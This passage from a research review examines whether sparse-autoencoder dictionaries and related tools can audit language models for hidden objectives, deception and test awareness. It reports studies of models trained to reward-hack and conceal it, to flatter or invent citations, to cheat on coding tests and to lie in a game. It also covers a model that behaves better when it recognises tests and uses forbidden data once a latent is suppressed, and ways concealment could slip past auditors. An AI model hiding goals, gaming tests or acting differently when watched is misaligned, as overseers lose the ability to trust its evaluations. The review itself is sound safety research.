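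A latent may be dangerous even if switching it off does nothing, so that result alone doesn't justify crossing it off the list. *Many Are My Names* reports that removing one latent rarely changed a behaviour it was known to be tied to, and suggests that other latents may carry the same information. Che and Li saw a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B with a single direction for unfamiliar things. Copying its value into questions about familiar things reproduced 89% of the difference in how often the model declined to answer, but removing it from questions about unfamiliar things eliminated only 7%. The model may have had other ways to reach the same decision. If a feature for concealment had such backups, an auditor could switch off each one in turn, see no change and wrongly conclude that none mattered.

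### Deception from harmless parts

An auditor who understood every latent and its effects might find none that is dangerous, even in a deceptive model. Segerie cites an argument, known as deep deceptiveness, that a system can deceive people even though none of its parts is dangerous. The deception comes from the pressure to achieve a goal and from complex interactions between the model and its environment.

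Suppose the company trains its invoice checker to write one-page reports that clients accept without complaint. The model learns to predict which findings a client will question, to prefer well-documented findings, and to cut whatever doesn't fit on the page. Each of these habits is useful in an honest report. But evidence of fraud tends to be poorly documented, and clients question it more than anything else, so the model usually cuts it first. The reports regularly leave clients believing their invoices are in order when the model has found signs that they are not.

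The auditors might notice the pattern and remove the feature that predicts clients' questions. If training then continued with the same goal, the model could learn to leave out findings that require long explanations, which would omit much of the same evidence. The new habit would look just as harmless in the catalogue, which does not include the training goal that produced it.

Some of the reasoning may also take place outside the model. Segerie repeats an example in which a system consults a recipe book and does whatever the book says. A perfect list of its features might include reading, following instructions and checking that each step is complete. The auditors would have to read the book to find out whether the system was about to bake a cake or make a poison.

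## What have audits with feature dictionaries found?

Researchers have used feature dictionaries to look for hidden objectives, harmful requests, lies and signs that a model recognises when it is being tested. In most of these studies they knew the right answer beforehand, because they had trained the behaviour into the model or labelled the examples themselves. This let them measure how much the dictionary helped and compare it with methods that need fewer resources.

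### Finding a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one group of researchers gives a model a secret objective and other groups try to discover it. Anthropic ran the best-known game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Its researchers gave a model the objective of reward hacking, or seeking high scores in ways the scoring's designers did not intend, and then trained it to conceal that objective.

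*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that the teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the training data. But if the successful teams had both the tools and the data, their success doesn't show which of the two they needed.

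Sam Marks, who led the work, later wrote that semantic search, which looks for text by meaning, was a good baseline in the game, although SAEs had at first seemed the best technique for such tasks. He concluded that understanding training data without interpretability was easier than his team had realised. The game therefore gives little evidence that auditors needed a dictionary to find this objective.

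Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and gave it 56 models to audit. Each was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using a stronger method for half of them.

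In each run, the agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

For the SAE tool, the researchers ran 50 general questions through the model and collected the 50 most active latents on each token. A language model then discarded the tokens whose latents had no common theme. The company Goodfire had trained the SAE for the ordinary Llama model, so it may have lacked latents for features that the hidden behaviours added.

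| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the model's internals. In each, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts, and without that help the same techniques did no better than chat. SAEs helped little on any type of model. On the models easiest to audit, the five tools that read or change internal states raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

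The SAE did help with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. The agent identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE. Active latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. However, three other tools raised the count to 14 or 15.

Another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that gave the right outputs only for the known tests. An active latent for the input and output formats of programming contests was a useful clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A third model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that use internal states helped find this behavior. The SAE tool's 50 general questions probably gave no sign that they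 came from one of those researchers.

Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of such evidence. They also warn that models with implanted behaviours may be easier to audit than models that develop a problem during ordinary training.

### Signs of test awareness in Claude

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the company's safety report on that model, describes an audit of a model with nothing deliberately planted in it. Anthropic believes it was the first audit of a leading model's internals before release. The auditors trained an SAE on the model's middle layer partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The dictionary was large (one latent they discuss is number 1,016,802). They then measured which latents were more active in the finished model than in an early version.

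The auditors used scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. On these scenarios, several latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had risen most. One responds to false statements and invented terms, and makes the model more likely to write words such as "fake" and "fraud". Others respond to fictional things, machine-generated text and writing about AI safety. The top-ten lists also included latents for colons in data files and fragments of words, so the auditors still had to decide which entries mattered.

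The auditors suspected that Sonnet 4.5 was recognising the scenarios as tests and behaving better as a result. It often wrote that a scenario was a test, but it might also have recognised tests without mentioning it. To measure the effect on its behaviour, the auditors suppressed ten latents related to fiction, tests and unreality. They also suppressed four directions made without a dictionary, each by subtracting the model's activations on one short text from those on another. For one of these directions, one text described a fictional scenario and the other a real one.

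| Test | Model called it a test | Misconduct normally | Misconduct with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In a longer test, the model had to train a content filter and had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". It normally left this data out. When researchers suppressed the latent for fake content, the model used the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules.

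Strong steering can damage a model, so the auditors also suppressed ten random latents from the same dictionary at the same strength. On the 100 tempting scenarios, this reduced talk of tests by a smaller amount and caused no misconduct, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. But the auditors could not rule out that some of their directions mixed awareness of tests with a tendency to behave well.

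They also checked whether the latents affected behaviour when nobody changed them. They sampled 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and looked at those that did not mention a test. In these responses, the latents' activity predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance, so the latents explain at most a small part of the variation in behaviour.

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good results were partly, but not entirely, due to the model recognising tests. Even with the most effective suppression, it misbehaved less often on the 100 scenarios than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time. The company recommended making audits of internal states a standard part of safety evaluation before release.

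This is the strongest practical result for a feature dictionary among these audits. The dictionary drew attention to a change in a real model that affected how much people should trust the other safety tests. Its advantage was in suggesting where to look; once the auditors had a suspicion, directions made from pairs of sentences also worked. In the longer tests, one of those directions and the latent for fake content each increased several kinds of misconduct.

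Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* reports that the company also investigated test awareness in a later model. In 2026, Anthropic trained another SAE to study Claude Mythos Preview, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of its methods. The labels for this SAE's latents included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". To find the latents that influenced the model's output, Anthropic used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each latent would alter the output.

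The suppression experiments on Sonnet 4.5 had provided the kind of estimate that cheema found lacking for the later Mythos 5.2.

### Detecting harmful requests

If a dictionary captures a model's concepts, it should help with practical tasks that depend on them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing this idea by trying to detect prompts in which a user asks for harmful help. They knew which prompts were harmful.

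The team trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. The test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's refusals, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The team expected SAEs to do well because a detector that uses a few meaningful latents should be less likely than an ordinary probe to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

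The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 latents could, but it did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, and it did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Some of the information about harmful intent must therefore have been in the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

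The SAE helped the team check the data. They found that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and removed these differences before making the comparison. This also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the formatting.

Smith and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results. Gemma may have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many other concepts, or Gemma may have the concept and the SAE failed to learn it. If the first explanation is right, even a perfect catalogue of Gemma's features would have no entry for harmful intent.

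The team gave SAE research a lower priority after this and similar results elsewhere. They still considered SAEs useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, but no longer expected them to transform interpretability.

Marks objected that detectors built from a few latents are a poor test of whether a dictionary is complete. He argued that such a detector might not work better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar data, even if the SAE broke activations down perfectly into understandable latents. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, and that such a shortfall suggested they had not found the right concepts.

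Marks's objection seems right for the detectors that use a few latents. It doesn't explain the result with the reconstructions, because a complete dictionary would have preserved the information the probe needed.

### A wider test of probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether a named athlete played basketball. They again knew the correct answers. They got their main results with Gemma 2 9B and checked them with Llama 3.1 8B.

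Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a researcher who tries several methods on each task and keeps the one that does best on a validation set. The researcher starts with five standard methods, including logistic regression, a common way to train a linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues then added probes that used 16 or 128 SAE latents. With plenty of training data, the researcher would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. However, adding the SAE probes slightly lowered the average score on new examples, so their advantage in validation did not carry over to those examples.

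SAE probes produced no meaningful average improvement in three tests with poor training data, which an auditor with few examples of real misconduct would also have. Kantamneni and colleagues ran these tests because SAEs might have a larger advantage when data are poor. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one of the two answers as rare as 5%, or put random errors in up to half of the training labels.

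They also tested eight tasks on data that differed from the training examples, such as by changing the language. Logistic regression again did better overall than the SAE probes, partly because the SAE probes relied on irrelevant latents. A probe for whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room" used a latent for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Using only the most relevant latent improved the score on the changed data.

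SAEs had also seemed useful for finding faults in datasets, until Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simpler methods. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they report that SAEs repeatedly looked promising but lost their advantage once they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

### Detecting and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAE latents could detect a concept in text and make a model write about it. The tests covered two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the labels of *Gemma Scope* latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly represented it.

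The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a passage containing the concept above one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is their harmonic mean. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single zero makes the overall score zero.

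| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Classifier based on word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows use the same dictionaries. When Wu and colleagues chose latents using labelled examples instead of the latents' existing labels, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionaries often had a latent that tracked the concept better than the one with the matching label. But counting words worked almost as well, so a latent that responded to a few typical words could have scored highly. Among thousands of latents, some will also match a concept by chance, as Korznikov and colleagues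 found with random dictionaries.

The lower score is more relevant to enumerative safety, because auditors going through a catalogue would depend on its labels and would lack labelled examples of some dangers.

Better labels can also improve steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled latents with the topic tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer websites. For each of 11 subject areas, they looked for latents active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. They removed latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches and adjusted the steering strength for each.

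In several subject areas, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as light fine-tuning had in the earlier benchmark, but less well than prompting. They also did fairly well without the step that removed latents with little effect. But 100 random latents with their original labels did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported.

The earlier steering scores therefore underestimated what some latents can do. But Jørgensen and Hansen selected the best matches, and most topics were ordinary, such as baseball. An auditor would need equally good labels for the whole dictionary, including behaviours that nobody has tagged.

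Prompting is also hard to beat, since developers train models to follow instructions. An auditor may steer for other reasons, such as to test what a latent does, and a model that hides something might not reveal it when asked. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as controlled damage, more useful for research than for running a product.

### Deception latents in models that lie

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested the dictionary entries that an auditor would probably check first. They adapted a party game in which players belong to two opposing factions. The model plays the secret leader of one faction, and the other players demand to know which side it is on. If it tells the truth, it will probably lose. All 38 models tested lied at least once, although some played only a few rounds.

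The researchers knew when a model was lying, so they used *Gemma Scope* to check whether the relevant latents were active. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy was reliably active.

They then tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by changing more than 100 latents whose labels related to deception. The model still lied about its faction, whether they turned a latent fully down or fully up. The same method did stop the model from mentioning bananas when they used it on a latent about bananas.

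A likely explanation is that many of these latents respond to text about deception, and a player can falsely claim to belong to the other faction without mentioning lying. An auditor who took inactivity in the four deception latents as a sign of honesty would have been wrong in most of these cases. Anthropic similarly found that latents for brain science and tourism were inactive on most passages about those subjects.

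In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels. They gave models 149 prompts about trading shares on inside information and compared the latents when a model made the trade with those when it refused. In their plots, the two groups formed separate clusters. They suggest that patterns across many unlabelled latents could help assess risk.

This is weak evidence about deception, because the groups of responses differed in whether the model traded, not whether it lied. The latents that best separated the groups included some for securities regulation, financial transactions and code for carrying out trades. These latents may only have reflected that one group was about making a trade.

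Linear probes have done better in other tests of deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite work in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Those tests used different scenarios, so their results can't be compared directly with those from the party game.

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, had more success controlling what they call deception. They gave Alibaba's Qwen3 4B a secret code, told it to keep the code hidden and then asked for it. They counted a refusal as deceptive. Most people would probably say the model was following instructions, so the study is better evidence about secrecy than about lying.

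Lim and colleagues used transcoders to trace the model's computation on these prompts. Starting from words such as "private" and "hidden", they followed the connections to the output and noted latents related to secrecy, concealment or negation. They kept the 112 latents that, when changed, could make the model reveal a code it had withheld or withhold one it had revealed.

They then studied the ten latents that appeared most often. Turning all ten down made the model reveal the code on every prompt where it had withheld it. Turning them up made it withhold the code on 21% of the prompts where it had revealed it. Turning down just two of the ten, one for obscuring information and one for secrets and confidentiality, was enough to make the model reveal every withheld code. Other pairs from the ten made it reveal the code 45.8% of the time on average.

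The comparison pairs were a demanding control in one respect, since Lim and colleagues had already selected the latents in them for their ability to change the answer. But the study didn't test random latents from the rest of the transcoders, so it can't show how much of the effect comes from secrecy and how much from disturbing the model. Disturbance may matter a good deal, because when the researchers turned the ten latents up, which should have strengthened secrecy, the model revealed the code on half of the prompts where it had been withholding it.

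DeLeeuw and colleagues could not change the behaviour using latents chosen by their labels. Lim and colleagues chose latents partly by their effect and were able to change the behaviour, though on a task where the prompt mentioned secrecy. An auditor can choose latents by their effect only after finding prompts on which the model misbehaves.

### Has any audit ruled something out?

Governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks and argue that behavioural tests cannot supply this evidence, because a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as a model without one. They think that evidence from a model's internals is necessary but that interpretability is not yet mature enough to provide it.

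No researcher or developer seems to have declared a model free of a dangerous disposition on the grounds that a catalogue of its features contained no sign of one. The table shows how researchers used dictionaries in the audits and tests described here.

| Study | Target | Was the answer known? | Use of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's auditing game | Hidden objective | By the organisers, not the teams | Finding |
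| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 hidden behaviours | By the researchers, not the agent | Finding |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit | Changes during training | No, though the model often mentioned tests | Finding, with a tentative remark about absence |
| Smith and colleagues | Harmful requests | Yes | Finding |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 properties of text | Yes | Finding |
| Wu and colleagues | 500 concepts per layer | Yes | Finding and steering |
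| Jørgensen and Hansen | Topics of online posts | Yes | Finding and steering |
| DeLeeuw and colleagues | Lies in a game, illegal trades | Yes | Finding and steering |
| Lim and colleagues | Keeping a secret | Yes | Finding and steering |

In the Sonnet 4.5 system card, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception, and that its analysis of latents that changed during training had found none related to deception or secrecy. It called these experiments "far from airtight" and said they did not conclusively rule out deception.

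The method would have missed several kinds of evidence. It compared two versions of the model, so a deception latent that was equally active in both would not have stood out. It also averaged each latent's activity over all the tokens in a dataset. A latent strongly active on one token in a thousand would have had the same average as one a thousandth as active on every token. The auditors looked at only one layer, using a dictionary that was probably incomplete.

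The conclusion also depends on how people interpret the entries. The latent for fake or suspicious content makes words like "fraud" more likely, and its activity rose during training. Anthropic had good reasons, including the suppression experiments, to connect it with recognising artificial scenarios. An auditor with only the label and the list of words might have classed it as related to deception.

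*AuditBench* could not have tested whether an audit can show that a model has no hidden behaviour, because all 56 of its models had one and the agent always had to make ten guesses. To learn how far to trust a negative result, researchers would also need models without hidden behaviours and an agent that could report finding nothing.

The benchmark's success rates still show roughly how little a negative result should reassure an auditor. Suppose the agent never raises a false alarm, and the auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has one of these behaviours. If the agent finds nothing using chat alone, the auditor's estimate should fall only to 39%. If it finds nothing using the best tool in the benchmark, which doesn't use a dictionary, the estimate should fall to 30%.

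## Can an incomplete catalogue still support a judgement?

Auditors who can't review every latent in a dictionary might review a random sample. Suppose they draw 1,000 of the 12 million alive latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, study each one carefully and find none that are dangerous. If a fraction $p$ of the latents were dangerous, the chance of drawing none would be $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. The auditors can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the latents are dangerous, but that limit still allows for about 36,000 dangerous latents.

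A bigger sample lowers this limit, but the work grows quickly if dangerous latents are few.

| Dangerous latents among 12 million | Latents to review for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 36,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 354,000 |
| 10 | 3.1 million |
| 1 | 11.4 million |

A single latent could be enough to make a model dangerous, and the auditors would have to review nearly the whole dictionary to rule that out. The table also assumes that they recognise every dangerous latent they see. If they recognise only half, the limit from a clean sample of 1,000 latents doubles to 72,000. No sample of latents can reveal a feature that the dictionary lacks.

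Sampling works much better for estimating averages. If 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen labels are accurate, the share for the whole dictionary is probably between 93.5% and 96.5%. Auditors would then know how far to trust a typical label, although about 600,000 labels would still be wrong.

Researchers in several programmes try to make partial knowledge more useful by asking a narrower question, changing the model, or replacing the catalogue with something else.

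### Listing only what changed

Auditors who trust one version of a model could examine only what has changed in the next. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare this to software developers reviewing the changes to a program instead of rereading all of its code. There may be few changes to review, because fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training.

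Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) used this approach to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

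The team used an SAE with 2.1 million latents for GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their average activity rose. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and found ten that made the original GPT-4o misbehave when turned up and made the fine-tuned models behave better when turned down.

The strongest of the ten, which the team called the "toxic persona" latent, responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. GPT-4o had probably learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning on wrong answers made it more likely to play them. An auditor who searched the labels for car repair or insecure code would have missed this. Ranking the latents by how much they changed revealed a cause nobody had thought to look for,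 which is one of the things a complete list was supposed to do.

The toxic persona latent also gave an early warning. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning answers were bad, while the score on the team's misalignment tests was still 0%. The tests detected misalignment only when the share of bad answers reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Wang and colleagues point out that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, they could produce it with a few questions, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. When they ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. But to find out which of those 100 caused harm, they would have needed questions that elicit it.

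*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) refines the comparison with a second model, fine-tuned on harmless answers in the same field, so that latents that rise only because of the subject cancel out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) locates the persona's directions before any misaligned model exists. If the persona was there all along, a list of features new to the fine-tuned model would not include it. Auditors also have to compare how active the old features are.

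Crosscoders are meant to find the new features. When a crosscoder compares two models, each latent has one value but two directions, one for each model. If the direction for the older model has zero length, the latent appears to be new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the sparsity penalty can by itself make a latent appear new.

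Suppose a latent has a value of 1 and its feature contributes only 0.3 to the older model's activation. Leaving the feature out of that model's reconstruction adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the squared error. With $\lambda$ at 0.8, as in the earlier examples, including it in full would add 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to the penalty. So training shrinks the latent's direction for the older model to zero, which makes a feature that both models have look like a product of fine-tuning. This fault and a related one affected most of the 3,176 latents that seemed to be new in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder that limits the number of active latents, instead of penalising their size, largely avoided both.

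Jiralerspong and Bricken went further by reserving some latents for each model, which let them compare models from different companies. They found a latent in Alibaba's Qwen3 8B that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for claims of American superiority. On synthetic data where the correct answer was known, their method recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, but it also produced more false positives. They consider this worthwhile for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than checking one too many. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports finding relevant latents in all ten of its fine-tuned test models, compared with six for an earlier design.

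When auditors compare two versions of a model, their list of features only has to cover the changes, rather than be complete. But they must assume that the older version was safe. If the earlier version of the invoice checker also concealed the supplier's fraud, the comparison would show no difference. If the comparison finds no dangerous changes, the auditors could conclude that the round of training did not noticeably strengthen any dangerous trait that the dictionary covers and the test text brings out.

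### Training models that are easier to take apart

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the model instead of the tool used to study it. They trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

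The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do it with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the quotation, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the type of closing mark.

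Another circuit decides whether to close one list or two when lists are nested. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average, and the model did make mistakes on long lists. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers used their understanding of the parts to predict a failure on inputs they had not tested, which is a small example of what the proposers of enumerative safety wanted.

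Researchers studied three circuits by hand, which they had picked because they looked simple, and each took about a day of one researcher's work to understand. Some neurons had a clear meaning on the task but also responded to other things outside it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports progress on reading weight-sparse models without choosing a task first. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

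In weight-sparse models, the neurons and connections themselves serve as the catalogue, so auditors don't need an SAE to find the parts, and there is no reconstruction error. But auditors can't apply this approach to whatever model a company wants to sell. Training weight-sparse models is very inefficient, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match leading models. Auditors can reach an unusually strong verdict, such as "the model does this task in this way, and will fail when the list is long", but only about a small model and a narrow task.

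They also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with maps that translate activations between the two. Auditors could then study the sparse model, which is easier to read, in place of the ordinary one. The results are preliminary, and the problem of the remainder applies here too, because auditors would have to show that the two models match on the inputs that matter.

### Taking the weights apart

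Researchers might also be able to separate ordinary models into parts more cleanly by dividing up their weights instead of their activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They express each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece measures how far the incoming activation extends along one direction and adds a proportional amount of another direction to the output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), a later version of the approach, calls these the directions that a piece reads and writes.

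A second network estimates which pieces the model needs on each input. Training favours as few needed pieces as possible, but removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, should leave the output the same. An earlier method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), tested random combinations. The new method searches for the combination that changes the output most.

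This condition discourages splitting. Suppose a model has one mechanism for dogs, and the method replaces it with ten pieces for ten breeds, each able to do the whole job for its own breed. On a sentence about labradors, only the labrador piece would count as needed. But some of the tests leave the other nine switched on, and since they respond to much the same direction, the combined output would be several times too large. An SAE is not tested this way, because it can leave the other nine latents off.

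The results fit this reasoning. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed the method half, one, two or four times their standard number of pieces, and it used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time. With transcoders for the same model, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The stable count is the best evidence so far that researchers' choices don't have to determine the length of a list of a model's parts, although it comes from one small language model and a few even simpler models.

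The list is less complete than its stable length suggests. With all the pieces switched on, and only a small remainder of the weights missing, the model predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With only the pieces that the second network marked as necessary, the figure fell to 8–12%. The large GPT-4 dictionary scored about 10% on the same measure, but it replaced only one layer, whereas this method covers the whole model. The search for damaging combinations also showed that pieces that seem irrelevant to an input can matter a great deal together. After 20 steps, the model still produced partly sensible text, but after 160 its predictions were nothing like the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a decomposition should withstand every such attack, and it is unclear how much robustness an auditor should require.

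The method adds most to earlier tools in its analysis of attention, since circuit tracing took attention patterns as given. In one case, a piece that responds to the word "it" interacts with another that responds to forms of "to be", and together they detect phrases such as "it is". The computation is spread over several attention heads, so a researcher studying the heads one at a time could easily have missed it.

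Weight decomposition relaxes the assumption that everything the model computes consists of features in its activations. Even though it works from the weights, it still depends on a sample of text, because the network that estimates which pieces matter is trained on one. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in that sample, nothing in the training marks the weights behind it as important. Auditors could in principle remove a backdoor without finding it by deleting every part that is inactive on approved text, but they would also remove legitimate abilities that the text doesn't exercise. For now, the method can support a positive verdict of the form "these pieces are enough to produce this behaviour on this kind of text".

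### Asking about activations in plain language

Instead of listing a model's parts, some researchers train a language model to describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) start with a copy of the model they want to study. They insert an activation at a placeholder in the copy's prompt and add a question, such as whether a statement is true. They train the copy on about a million examples with known answers. These ask about the instructions the model had received, the properties of a text, or the words just before or after the activation.

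The oracles were tested on 20 models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles did at least as well as any other method, including those that rely only on conversation with the model. The oracles had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model.

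It is hard to tell where an oracle's answer comes from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text, as any reader could. The question can also suggest an answer, so an oracle asked whether the invoice checker is hiding fraud may be guessing. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts in oracles trained on activations from secret-keeping models, so a "no" may be weak evidence that a concept is absent.

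*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a method that explains activations in text instead of cataloguing features. It trains two copies of a model together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The descriptions captured 60–80% of the variance, so this method is also incomplete.

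Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, suggesting that the model had inferred that the user was a Russian speaker. This led the auditors to faulty training examples in which the prompt was in English but the answer was still in its original language. The auditors also read descriptions for 50 random tokens from each test transcript. On seven of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of the transcripts showed signs that Claude recognised it was being tested, although it never said so.

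The team also studied the model from Anthropic's auditing game, which had left it unclear whether auditors needed the training data to find the model's hidden objective. That data included an invented research paper about 52 biases in the systems that score AI answers, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, and the model had learned to exploit most of them. An AI agent with the new tool could discover, without the training data, that the model was knowingly exploiting such biases. An SAE trained on generic text didn't help. It had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of a scoring bias.

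That is a real advance over dictionaries for this kind of audit, with two reservations. The describing model started as a copy of the model being audited, so it may have drawn on what that model had learned. The results also depended on the layer. When the team trained the tool on a later layer, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not the scoring systems behind them.

The descriptions often include false statements, such as naming a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, give more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, and confirm important findings by other means. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every activation in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

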